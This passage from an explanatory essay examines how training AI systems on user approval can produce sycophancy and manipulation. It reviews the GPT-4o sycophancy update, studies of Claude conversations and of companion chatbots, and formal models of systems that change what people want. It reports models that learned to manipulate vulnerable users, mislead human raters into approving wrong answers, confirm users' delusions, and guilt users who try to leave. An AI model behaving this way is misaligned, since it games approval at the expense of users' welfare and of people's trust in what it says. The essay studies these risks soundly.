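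The experiment shows that training on exploitable approval can cause targeted harm. It cannot show how often this happens in real training, because no real people gave ratings. The researchers chose what the simulated users would like, and some of their choices were unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and users who took up a bad habit always enjoyed it at first. The same behaviours appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but even these are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

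Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in manipulation when they trained the model on longer conversations, of up to ten turns. They had expected an increase because the model would have more time to influence the user. Training at that length was unstable, however, so they suspect that their method was too weak to test the idea.

They cite a study from the same period by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues to support the realism of their result. That study used human evaluators and found that RLHF could lead models to mislead them into approving wrong answers to factual and programming questions. This extends one part of their result to real people, but the answers were merely incorrect, and the models did not single out vulnerable users.

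### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A version of the problem occurred in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

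OpenAI's models already learned from several reward signals, covering such things as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes that affected the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

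The checks before release missed the same problem as the training. Offline tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In trials with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company went with the favourable results from the tests and trials.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a shorter account from the same week, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and gave too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to block future releases over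 behaviour problems, even when trials with users look good.

Unlike the simulation, this case involved real users and real approval, but it is weaker evidence of cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and did not report a comparison in which only the thumbs signal differed. It also did not measure what happened to the people who used the model during those days. In its accounts, OpenAI did not say whether the model treated vulnerable users differently, although it mentioned that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

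The episode is also evidence that people can notice and correct the harms of approval training. Experienced testers noticed something that did not show up in the ratings, and the company withdrew the update within days. A slower or more selective change would have been harder to notice.

### Approval in ordinary conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of harm in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The team included two researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude. By the team's definition, a conversation disempowers someone if it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less her own, or her actions less true to her values.

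A transcript seldom reveals a person's real values, so the study mainly measured the potential for these harms. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from none to severe. "Severe" distortion of beliefs meant, for example, that the assistant had confirmed a delusion or made up information. More than 95 per cent of the ratings compared with human ones were within one level of them.

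About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort beliefs. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

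Sycophantic agreement was the most common way beliefs became distorted, and outright invention was rare. In one group of conversations, users described ordinary coincidences as signs of surveillance, and the assistant confirmed each suspicion. Users typically asked for this kind of support and then built on it, which suggests that the assistant followed them more often than it led them.

In some cases, users' own words suggested that harm had occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, and often of having acted on it. In another 0.018 per cent, they showed signs of having acted against their own values. For instance, some sent messages the assistant had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because many people who regret taking advice never return to say so.

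Sharma and colleagues then examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up than the overall average. The pattern held for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions, and was consistent across subjects.

This is a correlation. People who confide in an assistant may rate more generously than people who want working code, and even within one subject the two groups of users may differ. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more challenging reply. Still, the finding shows that users do not reliably rate these conversations lower, as they would need to for a developer to prevent the harm using ratings.

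Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may instead have a robust desire to defer. Alice might want someone else to word a difficult message to her sister, just as she might leave a contract to a solicitor. If she would still endorse that choice after thinking it over, her thumbs-up is accurate and there is no weakness to exploit. The study treats deference as harmful only when it leads to false beliefs or to judgements and actions that do not fit the person's values.

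The ratings help somewhat in choosing between these readings. Approval was still above average when there were signs that someone had adopted a false belief. A wish to defer explains this less well, since few people who ask for guidance want to be misinformed. Approval was well below average when there were signs of actions or value judgements that did not fit the person's values. This result is partly a product of the method, because expressions of regret were among the signs the classifier looked for, so it is only limited evidence that people mark down bad advice once they recognise it.

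Raw approval is only one influence on a modern assistant, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude Opus 4.5 draft 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering replies, for example by ending with a request to be told what to do, and kept the 360 that seemed most likely to draw such replies. For each prompt, they then used the preference model to score up to 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and selected the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n selection.

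Selecting answers more strongly by the preference model's scores barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. For comparison, the lowest achievable rate came from a selector that avoided such answers whenever it could, and the highest from one that always picked them. The preference model's scores therefore did not show the tilt towards disempowering answers found in users' ratings, but they also did little to correct it. This result and OpenAI's account both suggest that other training signals can limit the influence of user approval, although the test used artificial prompts and an unreliable automatic grader.

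The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual. People may have become more willing to discuss personal matters. Users with ordinary complaints may also have stopped leaving ratings as the models improved, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of those rated.

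### What sycophantic advice does to people

Experiments can separate the effects of sycophancy from the traits of people who seek it, because they assign participants to assistants at random. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) began by comparing 11 leading models with people, and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them.

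The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. About half talked to a sycophantic model, which endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, and the rest talked to one that did not. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated its answers about 9 per cent better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. An experiment with 804 other people, who read about imaginary conflicts, found larger effects on their judgements.

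Random assignment means that the sycophancy caused both approval and a possible harm to rise. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a later version in *Science* in March 2026, reporting three experiments with 2,405 participants and similar conclusions.

These results do not directly measure welfare. People said what they intended to do, but the researchers did not check whether they apologised or whether an apology would have helped. Some people who blame themselves for a conflict may be right to stop blaming themselves. The experiment also compared two assistants, so it cannot show whether people would have been better off with no AI advice.

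Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, came closer to measuring how people's lives were going. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to four groups. Three groups discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI every other day for three weeks, and the fourth was not given an AI. People who talked to the sycophantic AI felt better after each conversation and found it more helpful. Over the three weeks, though, they reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions than people who talked to the neutral AI, with an average of 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale.

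The difference is statistically significant but small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory, so the result needs replication. People did not spend less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues think that the sycophantic AI changed the standard of comparison. People in the neutral group felt noticeably better understood by those around them than by the AI, while in the sycophantic group that gap almost disappeared. A statistical analysis is consistent with this explanation, but it relies on a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the assistants, not how well understood people felt.

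How bad the result is depends partly on the theory of welfare. A hedonist would weigh many pleasant conversations with the AI against slightly less satisfying ones with friends, but the study does not make this comparison. Someone who thinks that friendship is good in itself would worry more about the effect on conversations with friends, although three weeks is too short to tell whether any friendships suffered.

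The most direct evidence against the worry comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 people tasks from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting share prices and deciding how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

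The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63 per cent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. People who leaned in opposite directions still moved closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who decided alone. If they had simply absorbed the chatbot's arguments, they would have moved further apart, as 82 per cent of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted.

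A flattering adviser can still provide useful information. On tasks with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot were more accurate than those who decided alone, by 0.12 standard deviations. This finding is also causal, and it concerns how well people decide, which the other experiments mostly did not measure. On tasks that depended on personal values, people felt more confident in their choices, but this does not show that the choices were better for them.

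Sycophancy still made the advice less helpful. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less than the ordinary one did, though it left them no further apart than people who had no advice. A frank adviser with the same knowledge might therefore have helped more. The benefit came from information, and an assistant may have less of it to offer when it is asked whether Alice treated her sister fairly and has heard only Alice's side.

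This difference in subject probably explains much of the disagreement with Cheng and colleagues, since participants had no history with a share-price forecast and little pride at stake in it. The comparisons differ too. Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues mainly asked whether a sycophantic assistant is worse than a less sycophantic one, while Conlon and Schwardmann also asked whether it is worse than no assistant. An assistant can be better than no assistant and still be worse than it would have been without training on approval.

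### How much agreement people want

The evidence suggests that people approve of more agreement only up to a point, which would limit how far training on approval pushes sycophancy up. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, then choose one to continue with. Most (54.6 per cent) chose the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI tended to cite its objective advice.

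Conlon and Schwardmann used a more agreeable baseline chatbot and found the reverse. People rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less keen to use it again. The two results are compatible if people like more agreement than a neutral assistant gives, but not much more than commercial assistants already give. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may be near the level of agreement users like best.

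They also sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as their ordinary chatbot, and newer models showed no clear trend towards more sycophancy. The lack of a trend is reassuring, but the level of sycophancy at which Cheng and colleagues found effects on people's judgement may be normal. Because it measured only first replies, the test would also miss agreement that builds up over a long conversation, where Sharma and colleagues found many of the most worrying cases.

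If an assistant treated everyone alike, a peak in average approval would limit how far it could go. An assistant that adapts to each user could aim for that person's own peak, which might be very high for a few people. Sharma and colleagues found more disempowerment potential in conversations where users showed signs of vulnerability, though this is also a correlation.

Harm to so few people would barely change the average result. In an experiment with 1,500 participants, 2 per cent is 30 people. If an assistant worsened those 30 people's decisions by one standard deviation and left everyone else's unchanged, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, a sixth of the gain in accuracy that Conlon and Schwardmann measured.

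## Systems that change what people want

An assistant trained on Alice's approval learns to give her what she already likes, but if it stays with her for years, it could also raise its score by changing what she likes. Suppose its score is her satisfaction, which depends on the gap between what she wants and what she gets. She wants to cook five evenings a week but manages two. The assistant could help her cook on three more evenings, or gradually persuade her that two is plenty. Both would leave her equally satisfied, and persuading her is probably less work.

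Lowering a target can be good for someone, for instance if five evenings was never realistic. But Alice's satisfaction score would be the same if the assistant had talked her out of something she needed.

### A model with changing preferences

Most methods of training AI systems assume that a person has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues, who devised the example of Alice and the fast food, built a model that drops this assumption. They call it a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, and it has five parts:

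- S, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A, the actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a, taken in world state s and cognitive state θ, leads to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state. Each gives the score that a person in state θ would assign to the system's action and its result.

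The system's actions therefore affect both Alice's life and the standard by which she judges it. "The best policy" has no definite meaning in this model until someone decides which of her possible standards to judge policies by.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob scores being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores seeing more of them at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops, he returns to his natural state at the next step.

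Suppose the system maximises real-time reward, the sum of the scores Bob gives each step as it happens. Bob in his natural state scores the first act of influence at −100. After it changes him, he scores each later one at +100. Over H steps, constant influence yields −100 + 100(H − 1), while leaving him alone yields 10H.

| Steps (H) | Leave Bob alone | Influence him at every step |
|---|---|---|
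| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influence is worthwhile from the third step onwards. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over a long period have roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it makes the person's cognitive state develop differently than it would if the system did nothing. The definition covers side effects as well as deliberate influence, so the system doesn't need to represent the person's preferences.

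They also prove that influence can become optimal in a broad class of cases once the system plans far enough ahead. Suppose a person has two possible cognitive states, the world is finite and predictable, and one particular action moves her from the first state to the second for good. Let g₀ be the highest long-run average reward per step that the system can earn without changing her, and let g₁ be an average it can earn after changing her, as scored by her new self. If

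g₁ − g₀ > ε for some ε > 0,

then, for a sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward will change her. The system bears the cost of the change once and collects the gain at every later step. If making Alice indifferent to her health cost 500 points of satisfaction and then gained 1 point a day, a one-year plan would leave her as she is, but a two-year plan would change her.

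Someone who thinks welfare is satisfaction might accept this result because, if the numbers are right, Bob's satisfaction as a conspiracy theorist far outweighs his earlier distaste. Carroll and colleagues reply that adding the scores assumes both Bobs use the same scale, which methods of learning preferences do not guarantee. Each Bob would also have a reason to exaggerate. If natural Bob knew how the system added the scores, he could report −10,000 instead of −100, and the conspiracy theorist could respond with a bigger number.

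### Why the obvious fixes fail

One natural response is to stop the system from planning ahead. This prevents some influence, since a system that plans only one step cannot carry out a ten-step campaign. It also removes the reward for influence that takes time to produce results, as in Bob's case.

However, some influence increases reward immediately. In another of the paper's examples, a recommender chooses between ordinary news and clickbait. Clickbait gets a higher score when the user first sees it, but it disillusions her with the recommendations, which lowers her later scores. A system that optimises only for the next step chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon takes the later scores into account and mostly avoids it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Even then, the long-horizon policy for real-time reward serves clickbait at the final step, when there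 are no later scores to lower.

Changing the horizon can therefore remove one kind of influence and introduce another. A designer would need to know which kinds are possible in a given setting and how soon each would increase the system's reward.

Another response is to score everything by the person's initial preferences. Later changes of mind then cannot raise the score, so the system seems to have no reason to cause them, though it may have a reason to prevent them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep him one. If he drifted back to his natural state, the system would ignore his new wishes and make him a conspiracy theorist again.

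Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They give the similar example of a therapy chatbot that learns what a user wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, which he might otherwise have come to question. Updating the learned preferences from time to time may not help, because a user who is locked in will express the same preferences again.

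Maximising a person's initial preferences can also lead a system to change what that person wants. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would lose the ambition, hate the life and score every further step of it at −10. A system that maximises his initial preferences would still push him into poetry and keep him there, because it judges his life as a poet by what he wanted before he became one.

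### Whose scores should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each with a different answer to this question.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Influence it can reward | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Making her easier to satisfy later | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything that happened | Anything that wins over her final self | Ignores all her earlier objections |
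| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Keeping her as she was, or changing her to reach her first goals | Locks Bob in and makes Derek miserable |
| Natural-shifts reward | That of the selves she would have had without the system | Changes that serve those selves' goals | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment | None, since her preferences must develop as they would have without the system | Rules out helpful influence and often allows only inaction |
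| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Changes that pay off at once | Serves clickbait and cannot plan |
| Privileged reward | That of one self chosen as the correct one | Changes that serve that self's goals | Someone has to choose the self |
| ParetoUD | That of every self she could become | Changes that none of those selves thinks worse than inaction | May allow only inaction |

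Existing methods resemble several of these. People who rate a chatbot's answers usually do so after reading them, so standard RLHF is close to final reward. A flattering answer, for example, can improve the rater's mood before she scores it. Final reward also permits influence the most. In Bob's case it favours influence even if the system takes only one action, because Bob scores that action after becoming a conspiracy theorist and gives it 100, while natural Bob would have given inaction 10.

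ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. The letters stand for "unambiguous desirability", which requires every self the person could reach to consider the system's policy π at least as good as doing nothing:

E_π[Σ R_θ] ≥ E_inaction[Σ R_θ] for every reachable θ.

The system must choose a policy that passes and that it could not improve for one possible self without making it worse for another. Teaching Alice to cook would pass if each of her possible selves were glad of it or at least no worse off.

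Each possible self therefore has a veto. Natural Bob scores inaction at 10 and influence at −100, so by his standard influence is 110 points worse than inaction. No score from the conspiracy theorist, however high, can make up for this, and the only policy that passes is to leave Bob alone. That seems right for Bob, but a real person could become many different people, and almost any useful action might draw an objection from one of them. In the paper's five worked examples, ParetoUD recommends the default action in four.

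The fifth example suggests that unanimity is not a complete safeguard either. A man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always falls one short of his target. The system can make him more anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. Under ParetoUD, the system should do this, even though it means frightening him. Carroll and colleagues list the result as hard to assess.

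These very simple examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They also assume that the system knows all of a person's possible selves and how its actions would affect them, which a real system would have to learn from limited data. If anything, this assumption strengthens the paper's conclusion, since even complete knowledge does not settle whose preferences should count.

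### When is it legitimate to change someone?

Teachers and therapists change what people want, and their clients often pay them to do it. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but the nudge gives her energy, and once she has energy she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

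Diana's case has exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories, although some would think the trainer should respect what Diana says when she is tired. A formula that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so a designer who wants to help Diana and leave Bob alone needs some other information about how the system changes people.

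One source is the study of manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, identify four features that definitions of manipulation draw on:

- **Incentive.** Influencing the person raises the system's reward in training. A recommender could gain watch time by drawing someone into a long video series that she continues only because of the hours she has already spent on it.
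- **Intent.** The system behaves as if it were planning how its influence will serve an objective. One proposed test is whether it changes its behaviour when that influence starts to have different effects.
- **Covertness.** The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her, so she cannot consent or resist.
- **Harm.** She would have been better off if the system had not acted as it did.

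Each feature is hard to measure, and researchers disagree about which ones a definition needs. A system may have an incentive to manipulate but never learn how, or have no such incentive but copy manipulative language from its training text. Testing for intent usually requires knowing what the system expects its actions to do, which is difficult to extract from a language model. Asking people whether a system influenced them is unreliable because the question can prompt them to say yes. Judging harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and some influence that bypasses careful thought may be beneficial. Changing the default on an organ-donor form, for instance, can greatly affect how many people register.

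What happened to Bob differs from therapy mainly because it was covert and harmed him. A therapist intends to change her client and has a financial incentive to keep him coming back, but he knows what she is trying to do and has asked her to do it. Alice's assistant, by contrast, might change her by soothing her worries, without planning to change her and without her noticing. Some definitions of manipulation would exclude this because they require intent, while others would require only recklessness about the means. Alice's health suffers whether or not this counts as manipulation, so a designer concerned with her welfare has reason to prevent it.

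*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, proposes rules for acceptable influence. Kanwal and Tran argue that any system people use for long will affect what they want, so designers should try to govern this influence instead of eliminating it. They describe preferences as having four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of someone's identity, and abstract values. The system pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being under five constraints:

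- **Inner coherence:** it should not set the layers against one another, as when longer hours at work undermine the family life that the money was meant to support.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should approve of what happened when she looks back at the end.
- **Bounded influence:** the system should not shift her preferences too far or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate where her preferences depend on them.
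- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Bounded influence has the most explicit formula. At each time t, the designer compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀, such as minimal intervention:

Δ(t) = distance(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]).

Δ(t) must stay below a fixed limit at every step, and its sum over all steps must stay within a total budget. The choice of baseline matters, and for an educational system Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor, who would also change the student.

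These constraints can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's because they use information that the scores leave out. Conspiracy theories would typically make Bob's beliefs less accurate, whereas a nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana about anything. Reflective endorsement would rule out Derek's career in poetry, which he comes to hate. An assistant that soothed Alice by understating the risks to her health would violate epistemic integrity, even though she ends up satisfied.

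No single constraint would be enough. Reflective endorsement relies on the person's final preferences, so it has the same weakness as final reward. Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse the influence that made him one. The formula for bounded influence compares averages, so it could miss large changes that cancel out. For example, a policy equally likely to make Alice obsessed with her health or indifferent to it might leave her expected preferences unchanged.

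Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch, leaving open how to measure preferences, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where someone's existing path is harmful, as in addiction. A strict limit on influence would then protect the addiction. Deciding when to relax the limit requires judging which changes are improvements, a conclusion Carroll and colleagues also reached from a different starting point.

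### Evidence from recommender systems

Testing whether deployed systems change what people want is hard, partly because outside researchers need a company's permission to study its live recommender. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that companies rarely give it, since the findings could damage their reputation.

*Constructive Alignment* cites three results. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing which posts appeared in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In a randomised study before the 2018 US election, people who lost access to Facebook consumed less news, became less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. Research on recommender systems has found that users' consumption becomes more alike over time, while overall satisfaction does not improve.

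These studies support the claim that platforms affect people's moods, opinions and habits on a large scale. The evidence that platforms change what people want is weaker. Someone who writes a gloomier post after reading gloomy ones has not necessarily changed her preferences, and people may consume similar things simply because the system shows them similar things. None of the three results shows that a system learned to change people because this made them easier to satisfy.

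### Trials of AI companionship

Researchers can study chatbots without a platform's permission by running their own. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the trials described here. The researchers studied what happens when an AI behaves as if it seeks a relationship with its user, for example by joking, expressing emotion and talking about itself.

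The researchers controlled this behaviour with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that they added to the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model. They made five versions with strengths from −1, where subtracting the full vector made the model cold and formal, to +1, where adding it made the model warm and eager to befriend people. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to a randomly assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

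The design separates liking from wanting. Liking is the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. They usually occur together, but one can occur without the other, as in some addictions.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding versions on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people came to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

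The results for wanting were different. Each week, participants were sadder when conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended, by an average of 6 points, and this difference grew over the month. At the end, their intention to seek AI companionship in future was also about 6 points stronger. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this intention a month later, so the change seems to need repeated contact.

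Kirk and colleagues also found that about 23 per cent of individual participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. The AI's relationship-seeking behaviour made this pattern more common, with roughly one extra case for every 23 people assigned to a warmer version instead of a colder one. There was one extra case for every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a warmer version, compared with those who discussed politics with a colder one.

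The trial found no evidence that the month of conversations improved people's lives. Relationship-seeking behaviour had no significant effect on emotional or social health (0.00 and 0.04 standard deviations, respectively). People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with the single-conversation group suggests that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than caused harm, but the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random.

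Giving the model a memory of past conversations made no difference to how much people liked it. At the end of the trial, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44 per cent did. The proportion was not significantly higher for the relationship-seeking versions as a group.

This trial is good evidence that an AI's behaviour can change what people want from AI, but the differences were modest and mostly self-reported. Because the trial compared warm versions with cold ones, some of the gap in future intentions may come from cold versions putting people off. The researchers also set the level of warmth by hand, so the trial does not show that a system trained to maximise satisfaction or repeat use would learn to produce the same effect.

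In the trial, engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate relationship-seeking strength of about 0.5. A system that maximised any of them would settle near that level, although the trial found no benefit to people's health from it. The researchers also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour was increasing. The median model from 2025 matched a strength of 0.28. Developers who train on ratings of single conversations could be contributing to this rise, because warmth is most appealing in the first conversation.

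Smaller trials are more reassuring. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a popular AI companion, or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the reported effect on their relationships.

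For a while, the Replika group did want social contact more than the word-game group. On a five-point scale of how much people currently wanted company, support or someone to talk to, the Replika group averaged 1.95 on day 7, compared with 1.46 for the word-game group. The gap was similar on day 14 but was no longer significant on day 21. It is hard to say whether the change was good for them, because wanting company could lead someone back to the chatbot or out to see friends.

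Replika also did not prove unusually habit-forming. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks later, people were more likely to have formed a habit of playing the word games than of using Replika. This counts against the idea that companion chatbots are inherently addictive. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed effects as small as those Kirk and colleagues found, or a serious effect on one or two people.

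OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also ran a randomised trial comparing voice with text chatbots, and personal conversations with other kinds, as described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that after four weeks participants were less lonely on average but socialised less with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could instead explain both changes. People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but loneliness may have led them to use it more.

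Some companion apps already use emotional tactics on people who are about to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major apps, five of which did this when a user said goodbye. The tactics included making the user feel guilty, hinting at something she would miss, and describing the character as physically holding her back. They significantly increased engagement, but a user who stays another ten minutes out of guilt may not want the app any more than she did before.

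## Whether human values fail in unfamiliar situations

A system could also lead Alice astray without changing what she wants, by offering her something she has no experience of judging. For example, if an assistant offered to run a copy of her mind on a computer, she would probably have strong feelings about it, but it is much less clear that they would be a good guide to her welfare.

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised this problem in December 2018 in two short posts on the forum LessWrong, including *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* (GreaterWrong, 2018). Machine-learning systems tend to work well on inputs that resemble their training data and badly on others. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different, since the human mind is also partly a collection of learned modules that nobody designed with much foresight. He had earlier assumed that people had something like software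 bugs, which cause trouble only in rare cases. The comparison with machine learning led him to think that people may behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define range of possible situations.

If so, an AI could do harm while sincerely serving the people it works for. Dai described four ways this could happen:

- **Power and novelty.** An AI could give people so much power, or change their circumstances so fast, that their moral development cannot keep up. Their values might then stop applying or give more or less random answers.
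- **Irresistible options.** It could create things that some part of a person's motivation cannot resist, such as far more addictive games and social media.
- **Search.** By looking for what people like most, it could in effect be looking for the situations that they misjudge most favourably. Armstrong's siren worlds are an extreme case.
- **Arguments.** When people ask for help with a moral question, it could produce arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

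New technology can create unfamiliar situations and temptations, even without AI. Dai expected AI to make this worse by speeding up invention more than it speeds up understanding of how to handle the results.

Machine-learning researchers call the two kinds of failure involved distributional shift and adversarial examples. The first occurs when a system's inputs stop resembling its training data, as when someone uses a classifier trained on daytime photographs at night. The second is an input, often found by search, on which the system gives a badly wrong answer. To make one for an image classifier, an attacker calculates how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error, then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. A person may see no difference in the picture, while the classifier confidently labels a bird as a bicycle.

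### A game with creatures in it

Dai gave an example of a case in which ordinary moral reactions are not much help. Suppose that Alice is playing a game on a very powerful computer and discovers that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. Is it all right to shut the game down? Dai then varied the details:

- She saves the game first but never plans to resume it.
- She cannot save it, but she could recreate the same creatures from a random seed.
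- Identical creatures live in other copies of the game across the galaxy, some of which will run forever.
- Two identical copies are running on her computer, and she shuts down one of them.

He also asked whether she would have to protect the creatures from suffering, or give them happier lives than they would naturally have. Leaving the game running is not a safe default, because it could waste resources that might do more good elsewhere if shutting it down is harmless.

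One commenter tried to answer using a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who opposes the irreversible destruction of unique knowledge, perspectives and ideas. Under this principle, Alice may not simply shut the game down, but she may do so if she saves it and might one day resume it. The principle also implies that identical copies are expendable.

Dai replied with two more cases. In the first, two creatures live on computers that are isolated from each other, except that one creature can press a button to blow up the other's computer and get a small reward. If killing is wrong only because it deprives others of a unique store of knowledge, pressing the button is permissible, since the creature never had access to the other's knowledge. In the second, the creature can observe its neighbour's experiences, and the neighbour is suffering terribly with no prospect of relief.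 Under the same principle, the creature should keep its neighbour alive as a source of knowledge, and the suffering carries no weight.

The commenter answered that the principle was meant to make sense in a variety of real situations, not in every imaginable one. The commenter thereby conceded much of Dai's point, because a rule that fits familiar cases had produced unacceptable results in unfamiliar ones. Dai was also unsure of the right answer. He thought shutting the game down was probably acceptable only if the creatures would have more bad experiences than good ones and their value to society did not make up for this.

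### If her values are the standard, how can they be wrong?

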